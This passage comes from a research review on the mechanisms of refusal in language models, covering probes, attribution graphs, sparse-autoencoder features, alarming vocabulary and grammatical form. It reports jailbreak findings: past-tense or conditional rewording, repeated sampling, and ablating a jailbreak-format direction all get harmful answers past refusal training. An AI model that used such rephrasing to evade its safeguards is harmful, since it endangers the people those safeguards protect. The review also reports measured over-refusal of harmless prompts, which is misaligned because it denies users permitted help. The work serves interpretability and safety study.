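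Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, come closer to balancing vocabulary. They took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had Claude rewrite each one and write a harmless version that kept as many of its words as possible. In one pair, a request for a printer that makes passable banknotes becomes harmless when "stage money" replaces "twenty pound". They also tracked words that kept appearing only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, and had later pairs use those words in the other kind, so that no single word would reveal the label.

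They trained probes on up to a million examples and measured the error as 1 minus AUROC. Across seven base versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the error on these pairs fell steadily with model size, approximately as

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. The small and large models received the same words, so the improvement suggests that the larger ones represent more about how the words fit together. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, however, which give a probe more to work with. And balancing single words does not balance phrases. With a million examples, a probe could learn many telltale combinations such as "stage money" without a general notion of harm.

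None of these probes shows that refusal depends on the information it detects. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size, from which harm was easy to read, with a constant that carried no information about the prompt. The model then refused 23 of 24 test prompts, compared with 22 before. Harm was just as readable from the layer's output as before, so the information evidently reached the output by other routes.

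## Tracing refusal back to features of the prompt

Probes cannot show what refusal depends on, so several groups of researchers have worked backwards from the refusal to find its causes in the prompt. The refusal direction makes this easier because its strength is a single number that they can trace back through the earlier layers.

### The refusal gradient

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, traced this number in Gemma 2 2B. They measured the refusal signal $R$ as the projection of the last template token's activation on the refusal direction at layer 15. They then computed the gradient of $R$ with respect to the activation $x_i$ of each prompt token $i$ at layer 5, which is the direction in which a small change to $x_i$ would raise $R$ fastest. If $d_j$ is the direction of sparse autoencoder feature $j$, the feature's score is

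$$s_j = \sum_i d_j \cdot \nabla_{x_i} R.$$

Adding a small amount of a high-scoring feature to the prompt's activations would strongly raise the refusal signal, and adding a feature with a negative score would lower it.

The researchers wrote three harmless requests that Gemma answers but that are close to the point where it would refuse. These were the five highest-scoring features for each:

| Request | Highest-scoring features |
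|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination, the verb "pursue", military action |
| A laboratory experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, medical care, complex causes and effects, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, concealment, poor quality, fakes |

The lowest-scoring features for the hugging request included social gestures, farewells and greetings, which suggest an innocent reading of it.

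Borderline requests matter because the gradient may carry little information when a model already refuses a prompt firmly. The refusal signal may then be so strong that small changes hardly affect it. In the discussion below the post, Arditi called the three prompts "very cherry-picked" and did not expect such interpretable features for prompts far from the border.

To test whether the features could cause refusal, the researchers added some of them to the prompt's activations but not the reply's. Gemma then refused, and its stated reasons matched the added feature. For example, when they added the scam feature to the question about payment, Gemma declined to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal signal.

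However, the score ignores how active a feature is on the prompt. Suppose the payment question activates an invoice feature at strength 3 but does not activate a scam feature, and their scores are −1 and +2. The scam feature ranks first, although it played no part in the model's response. Multiplying each score by the feature's activation gives −3 for invoices and 0 for scams, which better estimates what affected this reply. The refusal gradient therefore identifies features that could make a model refuse a prompt, whether or not they are active on it. If the scam feature were present at every token, the later layers would receive something much like a question about scams, which the model should refuse.

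Some of the features are broader than harm, though. Adding the infectious disease feature made Gemma refuse the laboratory question, even though a question about infectious disease can be innocent. A harmless request could presumably move closer to refusal just by touching on such a subject.

The feature names are also uncertain. Most came from Neuronpedia, a database in which a language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most. Neuronpedia described the "death" feature as one for protests and law enforcement, and the researchers renamed it after reading those texts. The method also doesn't show which word in the prompt mattered, because the researchers added up the scores over all tokens.

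### From specific harms to a general signal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku back to individual words. They built a replacement model, in which 30 million interpretable features replace Haiku's MLPs. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output, and drew these contributions as an attribution graph. They traced back from "I", the word that usually begins Claude's refusals. Since the graph describes the replacement model, they tested its predictions by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself.

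One example was a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku writes advertisements for either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the combination, which produces a toxic gas. In the graph, features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activated features for the danger of mixing the two chemicals. Those features then activated features for harmful requests, which led to refusal.

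When the researchers suppressed the features for the danger, Haiku wrote the advertisement. When they suppressed the harmful-request features instead, it wrote something closer to a public safety warning, because the features for the danger were still active. Haiku's representation of the danger is thus partly separate from its refusal, much as Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness and refusal in other models.

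The request contains no openly sinister words, so a list of such words could not explain the refusal. The example therefore shows that refusal can depend on a combination of words. It does not show that Haiku would work out an unfamiliar danger, because this combination appears in many safety warnings and the model may have learned the pair from them.

The researchers also estimated how features influence one another across prompts. They found that features for assassination, criminals and blackmail feed into a general harmful-request feature. Features for specific harms are mostly active on ordinary text about the subject, whereas the general ones are typically active when a user makes a harmful request in a chat. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining,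 and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general signal.

This structure could cause over-refusal. A feature for assassination is presumably active on a history question about an assassination as well as on a request for help with a murder, so both prompts will push the model toward refusal unless other features distinguish them.

### When the model does not recognise the word

When Haiku was asked directly how to make a bomb, features for "make" and "bomb" combined into features for making a bomb, which activated the harmful-request features. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a prompt that disguised the word "bomb", so that Haiku had to assemble it from separate letters. Haiku began to comply with this second prompt. The features for the letters each contributed separately to the output, and the graph showed no sign that Haiku had represented the whole word before writing it.

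The harmful-request features stayed weakly active even after the word appeared in the reply. The two most plausible candidates reached about 30% and 10% of their activity on the direct question. Features for making a bomb became active only when the reply mentioned making one, and Haiku stopped and refused at the start of the next sentence.

The researchers then artificially activated one of these features where the word first appeared. This could make Haiku refuse immediately, although they used ten times the strength that the feature later reached on its own. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. In this case, refusal seems to have depended on the act and the object together, not just on the alarming word.

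Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that Haiku answers the question "How do I detect a bomb?" but refuses it when the letters of "bomb" have spaces between them. The refusal wrongly described the request as one about creating explosives. The two questions mean the same thing, so a difference in surface form, the unusual spelling, must have caused the refusal of this prompt.

The researchers made this discovery using the attribution graph, but they could not explain it from the graph. In a similar prompt with the same spelling, the harmful-request features received much of their input from error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature that would confirm this.

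### Gaps in the graphs and their labels

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Their graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they can show that information reached a token, but not why the model attended to that information or failed to combine "bomb" with the request for instructions.

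A graph of active features also cannot show why a model failed to refuse, because it leaves out inactive features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) therefore searches for safety features that should be active on a harmful prompt but are suppressed.

Researchers named the features in the graphs by reading texts that activated them, which can be misleading if the texts are too similar. In the published examples, one feature seemed to respond specifically to making bombs. But when Chen and Lindsey tried more varied prompts, the feature was more active on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" than on a request to make a bomb. It also responded to a bomb emoji and to a username containing the letters "bomb". A feature that looks like a harm detector may therefore respond mainly to a word.

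Researchers can make the labels less dependent on such examples. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automatically describe groups of features by what activates them and how they affect the output. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which traces responses to suicidal ideation, separates features into those that respond to the input, those that promote particular output words, and more abstract ones.

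Other studies trace the refusal signal's path through the model but don't identify which features it represents. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) identifies 3,000 of about 261,000 connections between model components that carry most of the signal. The model refused 95% of 64 harmful prompts when only these connections kept their normal values, and 20% when the researchers ablated them.

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), the signal in Qwen2.5 7B began at the token that named the harmful concept, such as "hack" or "steal", and built up over the next few tokens. Since the study compared matched harmful and harmless prompts, the signal had to begin where the two differed, whether the model was responding to harm or just to the word.

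### What safety fine-tuning adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the causes of refusal in the changes made by safety training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B further training on jailbreaks and other harmful prompts, and compared its activations before and after. At each layer, they found the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that best predicted the new activation $x'$ from the old one:

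$$x' \approx Wx + b.$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$. They split the difference into separate parts by singular value decomposition:

$$W - I = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

In each part, training adds an amount along $u_k$ proportional to the activation's component along $v_k$. The directions $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and the parts are ordered from largest to smallest, so $v_1$ accounts for the largest change. Pan and colleagues call $v_1$ the dominant direction. In the later layers, it predicted refusals about as well as the refusal direction did.

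The researchers used relevance propagation to interpret the directions. This method starts from an activation's squared projection on a direction and divides that amount among the activations that produced it. It repeats this layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until each input token has a share. The input features are therefore words and pieces of words, and they named each direction after the tokens with the largest shares.

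They illustrated this with one handwritten jailbreak prompt. At layer 14, the dominant direction drew mainly on words for the harmful subject, but also on "not" and a fragment of "ChatGPT". The second direction drew on words that presented the request as hypothetical or fictional, and the fifth on the name "ChatGPT", which is common in role-play jailbreaks. Averaged over the training data, the dominant direction at layer 14 contributed 0.52 to the dominant direction at layer 25. The second (hypothetical) direction contributed −0.11, which made refusal less likely, and the fifth (role-play) direction contributed 0.09, which made it more likely.

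A sixth direction responded to the typical format of one family of jailbreaks. When the researchers removed it, the model largely lost its ability to refuse those jailbreaks but still refused others. The model had evidently learned, in part, to recognise a format. More generally, the tokens identified by relevance propagation affect whether the model refuses.

The training data probably encouraged this. Jailbreak formats appeared only among the harmful prompts, so the format alone identified many of them. If the data had also included harmless requests in the same formats, the model might have learned something different.

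The method also leaves out anything that training did not change. Pan and colleagues note that a model may already recognise toxic content before safety fine-tuning, so that ability would not appear among the new directions. Llama 3.1 8B had already been through Meta's safety training. Finding several directions for format therefore does not show that format matters more than harm in the finished model.

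According to the paper's appendix, the supervised version of the training taught the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe rather than to write refusals. The dominant direction may therefore represent that classification more than a decision to refuse.

### Sparse autoencoder searches

The refusal gradient covers one prompt at a time. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched for features that matter across many harmful prompts in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much the first word of the reply would change if they replaced each feature's activation with its value from a run in which the model complied. They kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects.

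They did this for seven categories of harm. Features that appeared in every category (seven in Gemma, ten in Llama) they called refusal features, and the rest harm features. They based this division on the features' roles because they did not trust the automatic descriptions. In both models, reversing the harm features weakened the refusal features by about half:

| Features reversed | Drop in refusal features, Gemma | Drop in refusal features, Llama |
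|---|---|---|
| Harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Random features, 100 times as many | 5% | 19% |

This is good evidence that features for particular kinds of request feed a shared refusal signal, as in Haiku. But the test doesn't show that these features represent harm. A feature that appears only in the drugs category could represent danger, the subject of drugs or just the word. Searching only for features near the refusal direction may also miss early causes of refusal that point in other directions, which the gradient method can find.

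Framing also affected the refusal features. In one Gemma example, a word that presented a harmful request as fiction sharply weakened them, and reversing the harm features then had much less additional effect. The effect of this framing resembles that of Pan and colleagues' hypothetical direction, although the two studies used different models and methods.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched more widely. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a small set of features whose ablation would make the model comply. They found one for 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Together, the sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Some features had descriptions related to harm or violence, but most seemed to concern programming or punctuation.

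This is weaker evidence than it first appears that surface form is a major cause of refusal, because most of the features were not active on the prompts (1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of the 110 in Llama). Ablating them still had an effect because some became active when the researchers ablated others, apparently as backups. In Llama, 74% of the backup features became active on the chat format's fixed tokens, almost always on the one that marks the beginning of the text. That token comes before the prompt, and the model processes each token without access to later ones, so activity there cannot depend on anything the user wrote.

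The descriptions were unreliable in any case. Prakash and colleagues assigned some of Llama's features to types of harm according to which prompts activated them, and asked three people to assign the same features using the descriptions and example texts. The two sets of labels agreed only 13% of the time. The features themselves may also be unstable. The researchers cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

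## Alarming words

Feature descriptions are often unreliable, so counting refusals may be a better way to measure how much particular words matter. Kwon counted Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, with and without alarming words. Kwon pre-registered the experiment, fixing the word list, the groups of prompts and the decision thresholds before seeing any results.

### Four groups of prompts

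The word list covered eight subjects: violence, weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, extremism, sex, and fraud or theft. Any inflected form of a listed word counted, so "hacking" matched as well as "hack". Kwon used only existing prompts, with 120 in each group. Both harmful groups came from AdvBench, where some requests contain a listed word and others, such as one about insider trading, do not. Only 54 harmless prompts contained a listed word, too few for a full group, so Kwon drew on all of XSTest's safe prompts, which are designed to sound dangerous.

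| Prompts | Source | Refused | Average harm-probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, plain words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming words | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain words | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

The model refused all 120 harmful prompts that contained no listed word, so it did not need those words to refuse. But it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

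The probe gave those harmless prompts an average score of 0.225, which is not especially low for this probe, since it gave even XSTest's unsafe prompts an average of only 0.49. The score is therefore weak evidence that the refusals had little to do with the model's harm signal.

Kwon summarised the results with a logistic regression, which models the log odds of refusal as a sum of effects:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refusal})}{1-P(\text{refusal})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{harm}}H + \beta_{\text{words}}W.$$

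Here $H$ is 1 for harmful prompts and $W$ is 1 for alarming ones. The coefficients were 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words. Taken at face value, harm multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{5.12} \approx 167$ and alarming words by $e^{2.20} \approx 9$.

The figure for harm, 5.12, is not very meaningful. The model refused every harmful prompt, so the fit of an ordinary regression would keep improving as $\beta_{\text{harm}}$ increased. The value must therefore depend largely on how the fitting procedure restrains large coefficients. The figure for words is probably too high, since XSTest and Alpaca also differ in other ways.

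### What a 100% refusal rate can hide

Alarming words may still affect refusal of harmful prompts, even though both measured rates are 100%. Suppose the model's true refusal rate for plain harmful prompts is 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1. If alarming words multiply the odds by nine, the rate rises to 99.99%. In a sample of 120 prompts, both rates would usually appear as 100%.

Kwon repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, a less consistent model. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and 12% of harmless prompts with them. Harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 (coefficient 2.83), and alarming words multiplied them by about 1.7 (coefficient 0.55).

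Kwon describes the difference between 66% and 59% as small but real. It could easily be chance, though. With 120 prompts in each group, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{120} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{120}} \approx 0.06,$$

so the gap of 7 percentage points is little more than one standard error. The gap of 47 points between plain harmful prompts and alarming harmless ones is far too large to be chance.

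Another of Kwon's experiments also avoided the ceiling. When Kwon supplied the first few words of the reply, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and complied with the rest. The number of alarming words in a prompt was no better than chance at predicting refusal, with an AUROC of at most 0.54. The harm probe did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer.

### A claim that Kwon withdrew

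Before running the four-group experiment, Kwon concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, because a direction for harm and a direction for refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in the later layers on XSTest. Kwon withdrew this conclusion because over-refusal of alarming prompts can produce the same low similarity.

For example, suppose that activations have two coordinates, one for harm and one for alarming wording. A test set has two unsafe prompts at (1, 2), a very alarming safe prompt at (0, 3) and a mildly alarming safe prompt at (0, 1). The safe prompts average (0, 2), so the harm direction is (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0). If the model refuses only the unsafe prompts, the difference between refused and answered prompts is also (1, 0), so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 1.

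Now suppose that the model also refuses the very alarming safe prompt. The refused prompts average (0.67, 2.33), and subtracting the answered prompt gives (0.67, 1.33). The cosine similarity with the harm direction is now

$$\frac{0.67}{\sqrt{0.67^2 + 1.33^2}} \approx 0.45.$$

A single over-refusal has more than halved the similarity, although the example contains no separate feature for refusal.

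XSTest is especially prone to this problem because the mismatches between harm and refusal there are mainly refusals of harmless prompts. In the middle layers, on the four-group data, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the harm direction and 0.13 with a direction for alarming wording. It was closer to the harm direction, but the angle between them was still wide, at about 70 degrees. The correction does little to weaken Zhao and colleagues' case for separate harm and refusal signals, because that case does not depend mainly on an angle.

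### Vocabulary but not phrasing

Kwon sorted AdvBench requests by their words rather than rewriting them, so the two harmful groups contain different requests. Both groups share AdvBench's style, so a model that refused anything phrased that way would refuse both equally. The experiment therefore separates the effect of harm from the effect of vocabulary, but not from the effect of phrasing.

Even the separation from vocabulary is incomplete, because one of the "plain" requests, how to destroy a boss's car, contains no listed word but is hardly neutral in its wording. Both models are also very small, with fewer than 2 billion parameters each.

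Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, avoided some of these problems by changing one word and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. They tested eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on harmless but alarming prompts that the models refused. To find the most influential word, they first computed a direction for the effect of alarming words. They added either a harm-related word, such as "bomb", or a neutral one, such as "garden", to the end of the same prompt, and averaged the difference in activations just before the reply over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Steering with this direction raised and lowered refusal in all eight models.

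The researchers then deleted the words of a refused prompt one at a time to find the word whose removal most reduced the projection on this direction. They had a language model replace that word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model tested, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

Some of the synonyms changed what the prompt asked for. GPT-6 Luna, one of the models used to check the edits, rated only 61% of the edited prompts as equivalent to the originals, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 79% as equivalent. Among the pairs that both models rated as equivalent, the edit still reduced refusal by 2 to 16 points. For harmful requests, the corresponding reduction was 1 to 10 points. That is similar to the gap Kwon found in SmolLM2, but here the request stayed the same.

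### Words in context

In XSTest prompts that contain "kill", that word had the strongest effect on the projection in both the safe and the unsafe versions. But the projection separated the two versions with an AUROC of at least 0.94. The effect of "kill" must depend on the words around it, so the models do not simply respond to a fixed list of words.

Zhang and colleagues found another sign of this when they measured the effect of adding each of 71,583 words to the end of a prompt in Qwen3.5-4B. The word "bomb" had a stronger effect than 97% of the other words on prompts that already sounded alarming, but ranked above only 70% on ordinary prompts. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the strongest effects on both kinds of prompt.

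Adding the ten words with the strongest effects to ordinary prompts raised refusal by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. The added word had nothing to do with the request, but in almost 99% of the refusals, the reply treated it as part of what the user wanted. The word seems to have changed how the model interpreted the request, so the increase may not be an effect of vocabulary alone. A model that responded only to harm could also refuse if it interpreted the request this way.

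The effect also arises late in the network. At the position of the alarming word, the change in activations was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. Just before the reply, different alarming words moved the activations in much the same direction. MLPs produced 73% of the movement along this direction, and nearly all of it came from layer 18 onward in the 32-layer model. The shared signal therefore appears only after the model could have combined the word with its context.

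### Over-refusal in current models

Leading commercial models have almost stopped refusing the harmless prompts in XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent harmless prompts from several collections to six models in August 2026. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two other models both classified it as one.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
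|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

In 2023, by comparison, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts. But the much higher refusal rates on two newer collections, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, suggest that over-refusal has fallen less than XSTest alone implies. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar prompts. Some of the newer prompts may also be less safe than their labels indicate.

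Open models can do much worse. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B refused 89% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, though they used a different judge.

Jordan's table counts only refusals the model itself wrote. Some providers also run a separate classifier that can block a prompt before the model answers. For Opus 5, such a classifier blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, nearly three times as many as the model refused. A user would see a failure either way, but only the model's own refusals are evidence about the mechanisms inside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly says that the model rarely refuses harmless requests about sensitive topics, but that the classifiers around Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses.

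The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Across all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's study, including harmful ones, a search for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style, the search gave 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%.

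Models can also over-refuse more in some subjects than in others. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, including 12 harmless ones that each model received five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 83% and 100% under four other framings of the same prompts, so these refusals seem to depend more on the subject than on the framing, but 12 prompts are too few for precise rates. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

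An alarming subject is often not enough to cause a refusal, though. Jordan examined 265 requests, none from the harmful collections, for something usable, such as instructions or code, that a model sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled. When Jordan rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the model answered every time in 263 of the 265 cases. If the rewriting had made no difference, chance would have produced about 29 such cases. The type of request evidently mattered more than the topic, but the changes in phrasing may also have contributed.

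## Grammatical form

The experiments on alarming words changed a prompt's vocabulary but mostly left its grammar alone. Grammar can affect refusal too. In the best-known example, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that leading chat models often answered harmful requests phrased as questions about the past.

### The past tense

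Andriushchenko and Flammarion had a language model reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as past-tense questions. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if at least one reply was harmful. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 53%, and Llama 3 8B's from 0% to 27%. A second, stricter judge put GPT-4o's rate at 65%. On the first attempt alone, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests.

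Questions about the future had less effect, with rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. Some replies from OpenAI's o1 models fit the second explanation. These models reason in writing before they answer, and summaries of their reasoning sometimes included a statement that a question might be harmful but still treated it as history. Many of the answers were also too general to be of much use to an attacker.

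Refusal training in one language usually carries over to others, so its failure to carry over to another tense is surprising. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses.

They also showed that a model can learn to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense harmful questions paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. When the refusals made up 5% of the mixture, harmful answers fell from 74% to zero, but over-refusal on borderline prompts rose from 3% to 22%.

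### Eight forms of one request

The rewording had also turned commands into questions. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) separated the two changes, using the same 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless lookalikes on similar subjects. A language model rewrote each command in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional, a noun phrase, a passive question, and active questions in the present, past and future tense. For the harmless command "Teach me to play soccer", the statement might be "I would like to learn to play soccer" and the conditional "If someone wanted to play soccer, what would they need to learn?"

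Klerings and colleagues tested 16 open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and counted a harmful request as answered if a classifier judged at least one reply to be both compliant and harmful. Every model answered harmful requests most often when they were phrased as conditionals. The share answered was higher for conditionals than for commands, by 15 percentage points in Tulu 3 70B and up to 71 in Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the larger model had the larger increase in three of the eight model families.

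The classifier probably did not exaggerate the problem. It matched human labels on about 92% of a sample of 120 replies, and in nine of the ten disagreements it had wrongly labelled an answer as a refusal.

### How ten attempts enlarge the effect

These figures measure whether a model gives a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts, which is very different from how often it does so. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the difference with a simple formula. If each reply to a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in $K$ independent attempts is

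$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a command 0.5% of the time and to a conditional 5% of the time, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. Over ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 5% for the command and 40% for the conditional, a gap of 35 points.

A best-of-ten rate can rise even when the single-reply rate does not. If a model always answers one request in ten and never answers the other nine, both rates are 10%. If it answers every request 10% of the time, the single-reply rate is still 10%, but the best-of-ten rate is 65%. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's choice of tokens more random, its single-reply rate mostly stayed near 20%, while its best-of-49 rate rose.

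Repeating a harmful request can produce harmful answers without any rewording. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test of 50 unchanged harmful requests, with 100 replies to each. The researchers read the replies and found at least one harmful answer to about 42% of the requests, although individual replies were seldom harmful.

Klerings and colleagues used the same number of attempts for every form, so their comparison is fair. But a best-of-ten rate mainly measures what a persistent user could obtain. Single replies better measure how strongly grammar affects refusal, and they show a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, which the researchers studied in more detail, the conditional raised the best-of-ten rate by 60 points. When the model gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next token, the increase was 24 points.

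The single-reply results for Gemma, out of 100 prompts of each kind, were:

| Form | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 17 | 17 |
| Noun phrase | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Turning commands into present-tense questions led Gemma to answer 11 harmful requests. Putting those questions in the past tense added six more, which could be due to chance. So in this model, most of the past-tense effect came from asking a question instead of giving a command.

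Harm had a much larger effect than grammar. Among the conditionals, Gemma refused up to 76 harmful requests but only 8 harmless ones, so harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 36. Among the harmless lookalikes, using a command instead of a conditional multiplied the odds by about 4. (The first figure may be somewhat too high, because the 76 could include harmless replies that were not refusals.)

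### Harm stays readable when the grammar changes

These failures may occur because the models do not recognise harm in unfamiliar grammar. To test this, Klerings and colleagues built a probe like Zhao and colleagues' that labels a prompt by whether its activations are closer to the harmful or the harmless average. They computed the averages from commands only and tested the probe on all eight forms. Its accuracy was around 70% on each form, including commands.

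They conclude that the models' internal representation of harm is stable and that something else must cause the failures. The stability is good evidence that the models don't represent harm in an entirely different way in each tense. But the probe was only 70% accurate, when guessing would give 50%, so it could be missing many of the same harmful requests that the model answers. The probe also averaged activations over all the tokens in a prompt, and rewording usually keeps the main nouns and verbs. It could therefore be equally accurate on every form because it detects the same words.

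### Strengthening an imperative feature

Klerings and colleagues then looked for grammatical features that influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They used the refusal gradient to find sparse autoencoder features in the first five layers that could push conditionals the model had answered toward refusal. They kept those that responded differently to commands and conditionals in a separate collection of text, then chose the ones whose descriptions concerned grammar or phrasing.

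The most effective feature, in layer 5, was described as responding to imperative verbs and commands. Gemma had given harmful answers to 97 prompts across the seven other forms. Strengthening this feature at every prompt token made Gemma refuse all 97. Three random features, added at the same strength, produced refusals 18% of the time on average. Strengthening the imperative feature also made Gemma refuse 49–66% of the harmless lookalikes it had previously answered, depending on their form.

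This shows that the feature can cause refusal, but the random features are a weak control. The researchers selected the imperative feature for its influence on the refusal signal, discarded candidates that could not push the signal far enough, and set the strength to raise it as much as possible. Features with equally high gradient scores but no relation to grammar would be a better control. Lee, Breck and Arditi had already found that features for scams and disease could make the same model refuse harmless requests.

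It is also unclear whether the feature represents grammar. Eight other features passed the same tests, and six of them turned more than 90% of the harmful answers into refusals. The descriptions of two of those six refer to phrases beginning with "how to", which are at least as common in questions as in commands. These features may respond to requests for instructions in general, which would fit Jordan's finding that models answered almost every request that asked for an explanation instead of something usable.

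Weakening the imperative feature had a much smaller effect. Gemma no longer refused 23 of the 100 harmful commands it had refused before, but only 8 of its responses to them were harmful. In one of the harmless responses, to a request for a blog post in favour of killing everyone over fifty, Gemma wrote about how much the world would lose without them.

### Whether refusal needs an imperative

Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a "soft AND-gate", in which refusal depends on both harm and imperative form. They suggest that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal".

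They present strong evidence that imperative form alone does not make a model refuse. They gave three models 60 everyday requests phrased as commands, and the models refused at most 1% of them.

The evidence that refusal requires an imperative is much weaker. Gemma refused 98% of harmful requests phrased as statements and most of those phrased as questions. Weakening its imperative feature left 77% of its refusals of harmful commands in place, whereas nearly all should have ended if refusal required an imperative. In Llama 3.1 8B, weakening a similar feature, one for requests for guidance, turned only 3% of refusals into answers.

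One could defend the claim by arguing that a statement such as "I would like to learn to play soccer" is still a direct request, so it may activate the same feature as a command. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements may express harmful intent more explicitly than the other forms. But then the condition is directness rather than imperative grammar, and directness depends partly on what the user wants.

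The results fit a simpler account in which harm and directness both push the model toward refusal, and it refuses when their combined effect passes a threshold. An obviously harmful request can pass the threshold in any form. A less obviously harmful one might pass it only when phrased as a command, and an everyday request would fall well short even then. This would also explain why strengthening the imperative feature affected harmful requests more than harmless lookalikes, since the harmful ones were already closer to the threshold.

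### Whether a conditional makes the same request

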